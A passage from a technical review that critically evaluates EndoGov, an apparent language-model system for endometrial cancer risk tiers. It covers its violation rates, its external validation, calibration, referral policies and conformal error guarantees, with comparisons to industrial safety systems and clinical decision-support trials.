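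A similar error could affect far more patients. EndoGov's published soft-path rules assign intermediate risk to MMRd tumours in stages IA and IB. Both older tables class low-grade stage IA MMRd tumours as low-risk if there are few or no cancer cells in the vessels. About a fifth of the Helsinki patients had such tumours. Yet Dai and colleagues report that EndoGov matched the reference label for all 119 MMRd patients on the soft path. This perfect score could mean that the code is more detailed than the published summary of the rules, or that the labels contain the same error.

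Patient outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a table. Among 537 TCGA patients, 90 of whom died during follow-up, the hazard of death roughly doubled with each step up in EndoGov's predicted tier (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.60 to 2.52). This is good evidence that the tiers as a whole track prognosis, but it provides little evidence about any single rule, because moving a few p53abn patients up or down one tier would barely affect the result.

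### Double encoding, version tags and regression tests

Independent double encoding is the most direct remedy for translation errors. Two people each write a full set of rules from the guideline without seeing each other's work. A program then runs both sets on every combination of findings and lists those that get different tiers. This tests the priorities as well as the individual rules, so it could catch an MMRd rule that wrongly outranks the rule for stage III.

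The encoders should also report how often they agreed, after allowing for chance. The usual statistic for two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two encoders agree on 180 of 200 combinations, and chance alone would produce 30% agreement, κ is (0.90 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.86. Fleiss' kappa, which Dai and colleagues plan to use for their three oncologists, measures agreement among more than two people. An encoding can contain a dangerous error even when κ is high, since the 20 disagreements might include every patient with advanced POLEmut cancer. The list of disagreements is therefore more useful than the statistic. Agreement also does not prove that a rule is right, because both encoders may overlook the same footnote.

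Version tags address outdated rules. EndoGov already links each rule to its source passages and stores the publication year of each document. Each rule should also be tagged with the edition of the staging system it assumes, and each patient's stage with the edition the doctor used. The program could then stop when the two editions differ, instead of treating a 2023 stage IIC as a 2009 stage II.

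After every update, developers should run regression tests on a fixed set of invented patients whose correct tiers are known. Someone must first work out those tiers again from the new guideline. Otherwise, the tests will fail rules that were changed correctly and pass rules that should have changed but didn't. It helps to keep two lists, one of patients whose tier should change and one of patients whose tier should stay the same. The grade 3 NSMP patient belongs on the first list, and the MMRd patient with the same grade and invasion belongs on the second.

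Dai and colleagues estimate that a complete update takes 3 to 5 person-days, including comparing the guideline editions, rewriting the rules, rebuilding the database, regression testing and clinical sign-off. They say the neural networks that process slides and RNA need no retraining, which is an advantage over a model that has learned the old tiers from examples.

The estimate seems plausible for an update that only changes which tier follows from the existing fields. The 2025 update also requires a field for oestrogen receptors, a new staging system and a fifth possible label, and the old reference labels are no longer valid for testing it. Dai and colleagues allow two to four weeks for adapting EndoGov to another disease, which involves similar changes to its fields. The 2025 update would probably take between the original estimate and that figure. They have not yet tested the system across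 guideline versions. In the meantime, a hospital could identify the combinations of findings whose tier has changed and refer those patients to a doctor, which requires only the first step of the update.

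## End-to-end safety: how often the whole system fails

EndoGov can break a mandatory rule in two ways. It may receive the trigger and fail to apply the rule, or it may never receive the trigger and reach the wrong answer by another path. The end-to-end violation rate, V, covers both. It is the share of all patients to whom a mandatory rule truly applies whose final label breaks that rule:

V = s·c + (1 − s)·m

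Here s is trigger sensitivity, c is the conditional violation rate, and m is the share of patients with a missed trigger who end up with the wrong label. Take 1,000 patients with p53abn tumours and an invented system with s = 90%, c = 2% and m = 50%. The system detects p53abn in 900 patients and mislabels 18 of them. It misses p53abn in the other 100 and mislabels 50 of them. V is therefore 68/1,000, or 6.8%.

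The formula is exact for any group of patients in which testers have measured all three rates. It doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because c covers only detected triggers and m covers only missed ones. If testers compare the output with the current guideline instead of the encoded rules, a wrongly encoded rule also raises c.

### Five wrong labels in the audit

In the audit of 212 dominant triggers, EndoGov detected 201 and applied the right rule each time. Of the 11 patients whose trigger it missed, six still received the right label and five did not:

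V = (201/212)·0 + (11/212)·(5/11) = 5/212 = 2.4%

With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.8% to 5.4%.

Dai and colleagues describe the six as recovered by the soft path. It used the stage, grade and other findings, and happened to reach the tier that the POLE rule would have assigned, without finding the missing fact. A POLEmut tumour that is early and looks harmless may get a low-risk label even without the rule, but one that looks aggressive probably won't, and the rule matters most for patients with aggressive-looking tumours. So m depends on the mix of patients as well as on the software. The estimate of 5 of 11 is also very rough (95% interval, 17% to 77%).

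The choice of language model can affect m too. Replacing GPT-4o left c unchanged, but many patients with missed triggers go to the soft path, where Qwen2.5-72B made far more errors, so V could have risen after the swap. Dai and colleagues report only c for the replacement models.

### Errors outside the published end-to-end rate

The end-to-end rate in the EndoGov paper, E2E-LVR, counts only patients whose trigger the system missed and whose final label was wrong. This is the second term of the formula, (1 − s)·m. The audit excluded 12 borderline cases, including both patients to whom EndoGov wrongly applied the p53 exception. That exclusion made c zero, so E2E-LVR equals V in the audit.

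If those 12 cases go back in and the other ten had the right label, V rises to 7/224 (3.1%). E2E-LVR falls to 5/224 (2.2%) because the two extra violations enter its denominator but not its numerator. E2E-LVR therefore improves when testers add failures, which a measure of end-to-end safety shouldn't do.

Neither rate covers patients to whom no mandatory rule applies. EndoGov's accuracy of 0.943 implies 31 wrong labels among the 541 TCGA patients, and Dai and colleagues place 22 of them on the soft path. The hard-path figures here follow by subtraction:

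| Path | Patients | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 279 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Soft | 262 | 22 | 8.4% |
| Both | 541 | 31 | 5.7% |

All 22 soft-path errors were in NSMP patients whose subtype came from RNA. EndoGov placed 20 of them in too high a risk group: nine went from low to intermediate, seven from low to high–intermediate, three from intermediate to high–intermediate, and one from high–intermediate to high. It placed the other two too low. Dai and colleagues report 16 over-classifications, but their own list contains 20. For the seven patients moved from low to high–intermediate, the guideline's recommendation would change from no further treatment to external radiotherapy, although EndoGov broke no mandatory rule.

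Two of the nine hard-path errors are the wrongly applied p53 exceptions. Dai and colleagues don't explain the other seven. Some may be missed triggers, because when one rule's trigger is missed, a lower-priority hard rule can still fire and assign the wrong label.

False triggers need a term of their own because they affect patients outside V's denominator. Let π be the share of patients to whom a mandatory rule applies, f the false-trigger rate among everyone else, and h the share of false triggers that lead to a wrong label. The share of all patients harmed by either a broken rule or a wrongly applied one is then:

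W = π·V + (1 − π)·f·h

In EndoGov's audit, π was about 40%, and the published specificity of 96.1% gives f = 3.9%. Among 1,000 similar patients, V contributes about nine wrong labels, and about 23 other patients would have a false trigger. At the reported rate of at most one wrong label per twelve false triggers, those 23 would add no more than two wrong labels. If half the false triggers changed the label, they would add about 12, more than the nine from missed and broken rules together.

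### Perfect enforcement with falling sensitivity

Setting c to zero shows how much of the risk remains when the governance layer never fails. The middle column uses the audit's value for m, and the last column assumes that three in four missed triggers lead to a wrong label:

| Trigger sensitivity | V if m = 45% | V if m = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 94.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
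| 75% | 11% | 19% |
| 50% | 23% | 38% |
| 25% | 34% | 56% |

The conditional violation rate is 0% in every row, so better detection would improve EndoGov's safety more than better enforcement would. At the audit's sensitivity, cutting c from 0.93% to zero would lower V by 0.9 percentage points, while halving the number of missed triggers would lower it by about 1.2 points and could be repeated.

### The external test on CPTAC patients

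In the CPTAC test, where sensitivity dropped, EndoGov labelled 80 of the 95 patients correctly, an accuracy of 0.842 (95% interval, 0.768 to 0.916), with a macro AUC of 0.909 (0.871 to 0.945). The strongest comparison system, a logistic regression on the same kind of structured data, had an accuracy of 0.684 and an AUC of 0.829. EndoGov correctly labelled all 17 patients on the hard path and 63 of the 78 on the soft path.

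The results by tier look much worse. The intermediate row follows by subtraction:

| Reference tier | Patients | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | 51 |
| Intermediate | 12 | 11 |
| High–intermediate | 5 | 5 |
| High | 27 | 13 |

EndoGov placed 14 of the 27 high-risk patients in a lower tier, where the guideline recommends less treatment. About one in six of the patients it labelled as below high risk belonged in the high-risk tier. Accuracy was still respectable because more than half the patients were low-risk. AUC was still high because a patient's "high risk" score can be higher than most other patients' and still be lower than that patient's own score for another tier.

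All 15 errors were the p53abn tumours that the molecular module had labelled NSMP, so the p53 rule never fired for them. The 17 correct hard-path labels show little more than that the code ran as intended, because the reference labels came from the same guideline tables as the rules. With only 17 cases, the conditional violation rate could still be as high as 16%.

The total number of p53abn patients may not be 20. The sentence that gives 5 of 20 correct also mentions 20 patients whose detected subtype differed from the reference, and the fraction might describe that group instead. If there were 20 p53abn patients and 15 of them ended with the wrong label, V for the p53 rule was 75%.

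The result is only somewhat better under the other reading. Every detected p53abn tumour goes to the hard path, so EndoGov can have detected at most 17. At most 20 more were assigned the wrong subtype, so there were at most 37 p53abn patients, 15 of whom received the wrong label. V was therefore at least 41%, compared with 2.4% in the TCGA audit. The governance layer made no recorded errors in either test.

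Dai and colleagues suggest staining tumours for p53 as a cheap way to catch the confusion with NSMP.

### Failure on demand in industrial safety systems

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have long dealt with the same chain of failures. *Concepts and Requirements*, a chapter summary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), divides such a system into sensors that detect a dangerous event, a logic solver that decides what to do, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the decision. In EndoGov, the molecular module resembles the sensor, the governance layer resembles the logic solver, and the doctor who acts on the label resembles the final element.

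The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems of this kind. For systems that act only occasionally, it uses the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. V has the same form, with each patient to whom a mandatory rule applies counting as one demand.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group, works through a system that closes valves when pressure gets too high:

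| Part | Probability of failure on demand | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Three pressure sensors, of which two must agree | 0.000236 | 18% |
| Logic solver | 0.0000019 | 0.1% |
| Two valves, either of which is enough | 0.00105 | 81% |
| Whole system | 0.00129 | |

The system's total probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities for its three parts. The logic solver is over 100 times less likely to fail than the sensors, and making it perfect would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

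EndoGov's formula reduces to the same sum in the worst case, when every missed trigger leads to a wrong label. Then m is 1 and V = (1 − s) + s·c, which is very nearly the miss rate plus the conditional violation rate when failures are rare. The industrial calculation doesn't allow for a correct outcome after a missed trigger, because a valve that receives no signal stays open.

The standard sorts systems into four safety integrity levels. The weakest, SIL 1, allows a failure probability of 1% to 10%, and the pressure system falls in the band for SIL 2 (0.1% to 1%). EndoGov's 2.4% would fall in the SIL 1 band, and its CPTAC result would fall outside the scale. This compares only the sizes of the failure rates and is not a rating, because the calculation covers random hardware failures, whereas a model that misclassifies one kind of p53abn tumour as NSMP will do so every time that kind appears.

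The guide's first estimate assumes that an annual test reveals every hidden fault. A valve test without a leak check reveals only about 85% of them, and the rest persist until someone replaces or fully restores the valve. With realistic test coverage for each part and a larger allowance for sensors failing together, the system's estimated failure probability rises from 0.0013 to 0.0034. EndoGov's testers face a similar problem when they take the true subtype from the same database fields that the software reads.

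### Why miss rates don't multiply

Adding the failure probabilities of parts that must all work is cautious, since the sum can never be lower than the true total, whether or not the failures are related. Multiplying is different. People multiply when they have a backup and want to know how often both layers fail, and the result is right only if the failures are independent:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

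The second factor is often much higher than the backup's ordinary miss rate. In the pressure example, one valve alone would fail on about 0.95% of demands. If the two valves failed independently, both would fail on about 0.01%. The 61508 Association gets 0.105%, roughly ten times as much, because it assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves at once. By its formula, these common-cause failures account for about 90% of the cases where both valves fail.

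Two detectors can fail together even if neither influences the other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 p53abn tumours, 900 are easy to recognise and 100 are hard, perhaps because the sample contains little tumour tissue. Two separate tests each miss 1% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones, so each misses 4.9% overall. About 16 of the 1,000 tumours are missed by both tests, nearly all of them hard cases, whereas multiplying the overall miss rates would give about two.

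EndoGov's validator is the extreme case because it reads the same fields as the code it checks, so it can't catch a trigger that is missing from them. A p53 stain or a pathologist's review should help more because it uses different evidence. To find out how much, testers would have to try it on the patients whose trigger EndoGov missed, since its accuracy in an ordinary group of patients wouldn't show how often it catches those misses.

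### Scoring a safety layer by what it changes

Many systems add a monitor that rejects a model's doubtful outputs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for judging one, each an average over test cases:

- Safety gain: how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard: how far the monitored system still falls short of a system whose model is always right.
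- Availability cost: how much useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the system's hazard without the monitor, so a developer who reports the first also implies the second. Including availability cost keeps a monitor that rejects everything from looking ideal. Testers must also state how harmful each kind of error is. Guerin and colleagues note that many evaluations implicitly treat all errors as equal.

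Dai and colleagues simulated a policy for CPTAC that works like such a monitor, releasing the hard-path labels and referring everyone else to a doctor. If all wrong labels count equally, the original hazard is 15/95, or 0.16. The policy refers all 15 wrong labels, which gives a safety gain of 0.16 and a residual hazard of zero, provided the doctors label those patients correctly. But it also refers 63 patients whom EndoGov had labelled correctly, for an availability cost of 0.66. The system therefore handles only 18% of patients, all of them correctly.

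*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the three measures to a vision model for landing aircraft and reports a less extreme trade-off. The model made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. The total hazard rose under every type of image corruption tested, so the original figures would not hold in bad conditions.

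Measuring how much a safeguard improves safety requires running the same cases with and without it. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations in which testers do this for a safety monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Testers of a governance layer can make the same comparison by switching off its rules.

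A safety layer can also do harm. Guerin and colleagues define safety gain so that it can be negative, because rejecting a correct output is sometimes dangerous in itself. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue more broadly in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a fix for one part of a system often weakens another. Their paper is a perspective without new data, but medicine has a well-documented case of this problem.

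### A hard stop that worked too well

Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole. In 2006, two academic medical centres in Philadelphia began a randomised trial of a near-hard stop, an alert that made it very difficult to order the two drugs together. They assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the alert or standard practice.

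Clinicians who saw the alert complied more often, dropping the order in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because the alert had delayed urgently needed treatment for four patients, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, none of the four was harmed by the delay.

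Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 50. Whether that is too many depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented. That number can't be determined from the measure of success, which recorded only whether the clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes. A dropped order counted as the desired response even if the patient needed the drug.

The rule was reasonable for most patients but had no working exception for those who needed both drugs at once. This weakness would be worse in a system that enforces rules in code if nobody could override them. An evaluation that counts violations should therefore also count patients for whom following the rule caused harm or delay.

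### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried both rules and a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its record system to remind clinicians of national guidelines. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work was under way at the same time. Serious gaps remained in how clinicians took histories, made diagnoses and managed patients, because the rules covered only some common conditions. High compliance was therefore weak evidence about the quality of care in visits that no rule covered, just as EndoGov's hard-path results are weak evidence about its soft path.

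Penda's later tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background of each visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it. AI Consult has no mandatory rules like EndoGov's, so its results are evidence about safety nets for clinicians, not about enforcement in code.

Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, but chance could explain that difference.

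Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

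The tool did improve the process of care. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge a treatment plan appropriate in the AI group (adjusted odds ratio, 1.71). Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 92% of the warnings as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision was justified in just 28.4% of cases.

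Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could detect only a large difference and doesn't rule out an effect on patients. Its estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Penda's standards were already high, and most people with minor infections recover whatever their clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. The two studies do establish that fewer documented errors, even across tens of thousands of visits, can't substitute for a measured improvement in health.

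### What EndoGov's survival analysis can show

Dai and colleagues' survival analysis of the TCGA patients comes closest to measuring patient outcomes. Patients labelled high-risk died at about 7.3 times the rate of those labelled low-risk (95% interval, 2.9 to 18.3). This is consistent with risk roughly doubling at each tier, since three doublings would give a ratio of eight.

Dai and colleagues report no survival analysis for the fusion models or the reference labels, so the result doesn't show that EndoGov predicts survival better than a simpler method. Tumour stage alone predicts survival, so any system that uses it will produce tiers that differ in survival. Dai and colleagues also did not check whether the ratio between the tiers' death rates stays constant over time, as their model assumes.

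The analysis is even less informative about violations. Overtreatment in particular would barely affect the survival curves, because a low-risk patient who has unnecessary radiotherapy will usually survive. Her survival would count in favour of the label if she were in the low tier, and only slightly against it otherwise.

Above all, these patients were treated before EndoGov existed, so the survival curves do not show what would have happened if doctors had followed its labels. Treatment may also have reduced the survival differences between the tiers, because patients whom doctors recognised as high-risk probably received more of it. Showing that EndoGov helps patients would require a cluster randomised trial of the kind van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

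## Calibration: whether stated confidence can be trusted

EndoGov gave 31 of the 541 TCGA patients the wrong label. Doctors could catch many of these errors if the system's stated confidence showed which labels to doubt. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it releases at 80% confidence are correct.

Good calibration doesn't require good discrimination. If 40% of patients are low-risk and a system labels every patient low-risk with 40% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish low-risk patients from the others.

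### Expected calibration error

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, and then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N the total number, acc_b the share in the bin that were right, and conf_b their average confidence. An invented example with 100 patients and three bins gives an ECE of 0.070:

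| Stated confidence | Patients | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.030 |

Chance alone keeps ECE above zero. In a bin of 50 patients where the system's true accuracy is 90%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about three percentage points.

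ECE also depends on which question testers ask. Suppose a system labels 100 patients low-risk with 90% confidence and gives each a zero probability of being high-risk. If 60 are low-risk and 40 intermediate, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high, so the four-class ECE is 0.30. If testers ask only whether each patient is high-risk, the zero probabilities are all correct, so the binary ECE is zero. Dai and colleagues report four-class figures and warn against comparing them with binary ones.

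### How a low ECE can hide errors

Within a bin, overconfidence about some patients can cancel underconfidence about others. EndoGov's soft path gave the right label to all 119 MMRd patients but to only 121 of the 143 NSMP patients, or 91.6% of the two groups together. If it had stated 91.6% confidence for everyone, its soft-path ECE would have been zero, even though its confidence would have been 8 percentage points too low for MMRd patients and 7 too high for NSMP patients. Calculating the gap for each subtype and averaging across patients would give 0.076.

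Errors in a small group barely affect ECE. If a system were wrong with full confidence about five of the 48 POLEmut patients, those errors would add at most 0.009 to the ECE for all 541 patients.

An example from outside medicine shows how much calibration can differ between groups. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models that decide whether to flag a text as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones. It flagged nearly everything, so it was usually right about harmful texts and wrong about benign ones.

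Splitting calibration results by true class can mislead, because nobody knows the true class when the model states its confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident about benign texts if most of its errors are on them. Grouping texts by features the system can identify in advance, such as the detected subtype or the source of the molecular result, avoids this problem.

### Why a mandatory rule doesn't justify full confidence

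EndoGov sets its confidence to 1.0 whenever a hard rule fires. The rule then determines the label, but the label is right only if the trigger is real, the encoded rule matches the guideline and the code applies the rule correctly. Nine of the 279 labels set by hard rules were wrong, so the measured accuracy was 96.8%.

The system also discards information about its own uncertainty. When the molecular module infers a subtype from RNA, it reports a confidence based on how closely the patient's RNA profile resembles that subtype's average profile. But if the subtype activates a hard rule, the published algorithm sets the final confidence to 1.0. A tumour that only weakly resembles p53abn therefore gets the same stated confidence as one with a direct test result.

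A justified figure starts from the trigger's positive predictive value, q:

confidence = q·e + (1 − q)·a

Here e is the share of patients with a real, detected trigger who get the right label, so it covers both rule fidelity and enforcement. The variable a is the share of false triggers that lead to the right label by coincidence. Setting a to zero is cautious, because a hospital can't rely on coincidence.

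For the p53 rule, q is 95.2%. Two of the 158 real cases got the wrong label, so e is 98.7%. The justified confidence is 0.952 × 0.987, or 0.94. For the POLE rule it is 0.98, but that rule fired only 49 times, so the 95% interval extends down to 0.89. Both figures are probably too high, because the reference subtypes came from the same database fields that EndoGov reads.

The figure can be much lower in another hospital. In the earlier example of a detector for POLEmut tumours, q was only 64%. Suppose the encoded rule is also wrong for 2% of the real cases because their cancer is advanced. The justified confidence in applying a rule that can lead doctors to withhold treatment is then 0.64 × 0.98, or about 0.63.

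*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) argues that the confidence behind a governance decision should match observed frequencies where these can be checked, and should combine evidence from several sources by specified rules. The formula applies both requirements to a single patient's label, and a constant confidence of 1.0 meets neither.

Missed triggers can also produce false certainty, for example when EndoGov misses a POLE mutation and the histology rule fires as a result. Testers therefore have to count such patients as errors when they calculate e for that rule.

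### EndoGov compared with simpler systems

A system that always states a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE equal to its error rate. The last column gives that figure for each system, for comparison with the ECE that Dai and colleagues measured:

| System | Accuracy | Measured ECE | ECE with constant certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o with rules added afterwards | 0.529 | 0.388 | 0.471 |
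| Hard rules plus logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.116 |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 0.791 | 0.081 | 0.209 |

The rules-only system's ECE of 0.200 exactly matches its error rate, which suggests that the system treated every label as certain. The ECE therefore reflects the missing confidence estimates as well as the wrong labels.

Hard rules plus logistic regression had a better ECE than EndoGov but got about 63 labels wrong, compared with EndoGov's 31. On these figures, EndoGov is the better choice for a hospital that wants the fewest errors. The logistic regression's good calibration is unsurprising because training fits its probabilities directly to the observed outcomes. ECE is a poor guide to accuracy, since the Qwen version made far more errors than the GPT-4o version with almost the same ECE.

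With GPT-4o, EndoGov's ECE was higher than it would have been if the system had assigned every patient a confidence of 1.0. If ECE compares accuracy with confidence in the chosen tier, as the rules-only result suggests, some of EndoGov's confidence values must have been too low, because overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate. The soft path may be the source. Dai and colleagues' referral simulation used only two confidence values, 1.0 and 0.75. The soft path was right 91.6% of the time, so it would be underconfident if its confidence was usually 0.75.

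The paper gives no margin of error for these ECEs. In a separate check of retrieval settings, it reports an ECE of about 0.03 and an accuracy of about 0.96, without explaining why both are better than the main results.

### Temperature scaling

A common way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling. The model gives each tier k a score z_k, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

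p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Developers choose the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled cases, then test it on others. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 does the opposite. With two classes and T = 2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The tier with the highest score stays the same, so the label and the accuracy don't change.

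Dai and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut the soft-path ECE by 80% without affecting accuracy. Temperature scaling can't correct the hard path, where confidence is a constant 1.0 that isn't computed from scores. The nine hard-path errors contribute about 0.017 to the overall ECE of 0.075, which leaves about 0.058 for the soft path if the two paths fall into separate bins. An 80% cut would reduce the soft path's contribution to about 0.012. More than half of the remaining ECE would then come from the hard path, and developers could reduce that part only by replacing the 1.0 with a measured figure.

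The MMRd and NSMP errors may also still cancel each other out after correction with a single temperature, and the paper does not report soft-path ECE for each subtype. A hospital also cannot assume that the correction will work for its own patients. Soft-path accuracy was 91.6% in TCGA but only 80.8% in CPTAC, so confidence that matched accuracy in TCGA would be about 11 points too high in CPTAC.

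### Referring doubtful cases to a doctor

Selective prediction means releasing only some of a system's answers and referring the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers released, and selective risk is the error rate among the released answers. Releasing fewer answers usually lowers the risk but gives more work to the people who handle the referrals, such as doctors.

Besides the CPTAC policy described earlier, which released only hard-path labels, Dai and colleagues simulated releasing only patients with direct molecular results in TCGA. The TCGA hard-path row follows from the counts for each path:

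| Patients released | Coverage | Wrong labels released |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, everyone | 541 (100%) | 31 (5.7%) |
| TCGA, direct molecular results only | 365 (67%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| TCGA, hard path only | 279 (52%) | 9 (3.2%) |
| CPTAC, everyone | 95 (100%) | 15 (15.8%) |
| CPTAC, hard path only | 17 (18%) | 0 |

The paper gives the coverage for direct results as 66.9%, but 365 of 541 is 67.5%. In TCGA, releasing labels by detection source worked better than releasing only those with a confidence of 1.0, because it released labels for more patients with fewer errors. It referred 176 patients for review and caught 26 errors, about one for every seven reviews. However, the policy may work partly because it refers NSMP patients, the hardest group. A hospital that rarely sequences tumours would have to refer almost everyone.

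The CPTAC result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference labels and the rules come from the same source. Chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of errors among the 17 patients, since a random selection of 17 would have included no errors only about 4% of the time.

Dai and colleagues also tried referring patients when EndoGov's stated probability fell below a threshold. They found this uninformative and blame overconfidence. But overconfidence alone doesn't prevent useful referral, since a hospital can raise the threshold as long as wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. More likely, EndoGov's confidence doesn't rank cases usefully, perhaps because many cases share the same value.

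Hu found that a better-calibrated model is not always better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.127, but after the half of its answers with the lowest confidence went to reviewers, it was still wrong on 24.7% of the rest. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE (0.168), but referring half its answers in the same way cut its error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%. Hospitals planning to refer doubtful cases should therefore compare systems by selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases not referred, at the referral rate their reviewers can handle.

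### Error limits with a statistical guarantee

A well-calibrated model can still make many confident errors if the predictions are hard. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours. Its ECE was only 0.029, but its predictions were wrong for 222 of 1,000 patients. A confidence-based gate referred 235 patients and caught 81 of the errors. The other 141 errors passed the gate because even a calibrated model is wrong in about one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence.

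The gate also used scores for the quality of the model's explanation and its agreement with guideline statements. These scores barely varied between patients, so using confidence alone would have led to the same decision in 99.4% of cases. The guideline statements were simplified placeholders, so the result doesn't show how a proper measure of guideline agreement would perform.

Yu and colleagues then tested a threshold with a guaranteed error limit:

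1. The hospital sets an error budget, such as 10% of released predictions.
2. Using patients with known outcomes, it tests 26 possible confidence thresholds, with a stricter standard of proof because it is testing so many.
3. It chooses the lowest threshold for which the data show that the error rate stays within the budget. If none passes, it releases nothing.

The chosen threshold has at least a 95% probability of keeping the true error rate within the error budget for new patients from the same population. For predictions of death in hospital, the method released 86% to 97% of cases at a 10% budget. For prolonged stays, it released an average of 15% at a 20% budget, and nothing in half of the test runs.

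The mortality result is less impressive than it sounds because only about 11% of the patients died. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong 11% of the time and would almost meet the error budget. Meeting a budget for overall errors is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate for the patients who die.

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. In the split version, developers use a separate calibration set of patients to measure how poorly the model's probabilities fit the true labels, then set a cut-off that about 90% of those patients meet. For a new patient, the system lists every label that meets the cut-off, and the list includes the true label at least 90% of the time on average. A hospital can release cases with one label on the list and refer the others. The guarantee requires only that the calibration patients and new patients be exchangeable, which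 roughly means that their order carries no information (*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting*, 2026).

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, found a serious gap in this guarantee using data on 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The system released a patient without review if "no death within two years" was the only label on the list. After a correction for the lower death rate in this group, the share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%, while overall coverage of the true label only fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The study is small and its 200 test runs reuse the same patients, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere.

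The mathematics explains why this can happen. If the guarantee allows an error rate of α and a group makes up a share π of all patients, the guaranteed coverage for that group is only:

1 − α/π

With α = 10% and π = 22.8%, the formula gives 56%. POLEmut patients make up 8.9% of the TCGA group, so for them it gives a number below zero, which means a system could leave the right label off the list for every POLEmut patient and still meet its 90% guarantee.

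Setting a separate cut-off for each class closes the gap but requires enough cases in each class. In Li and colleagues' study, this approach reduced the share of deaths released without review to 1.7%, mainly by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. A group needs at least nine calibration patients for a usable cut-off at 90% coverage, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. TCGA's 48 POLEmut patients would therefore be too few for a 99% guarantee.

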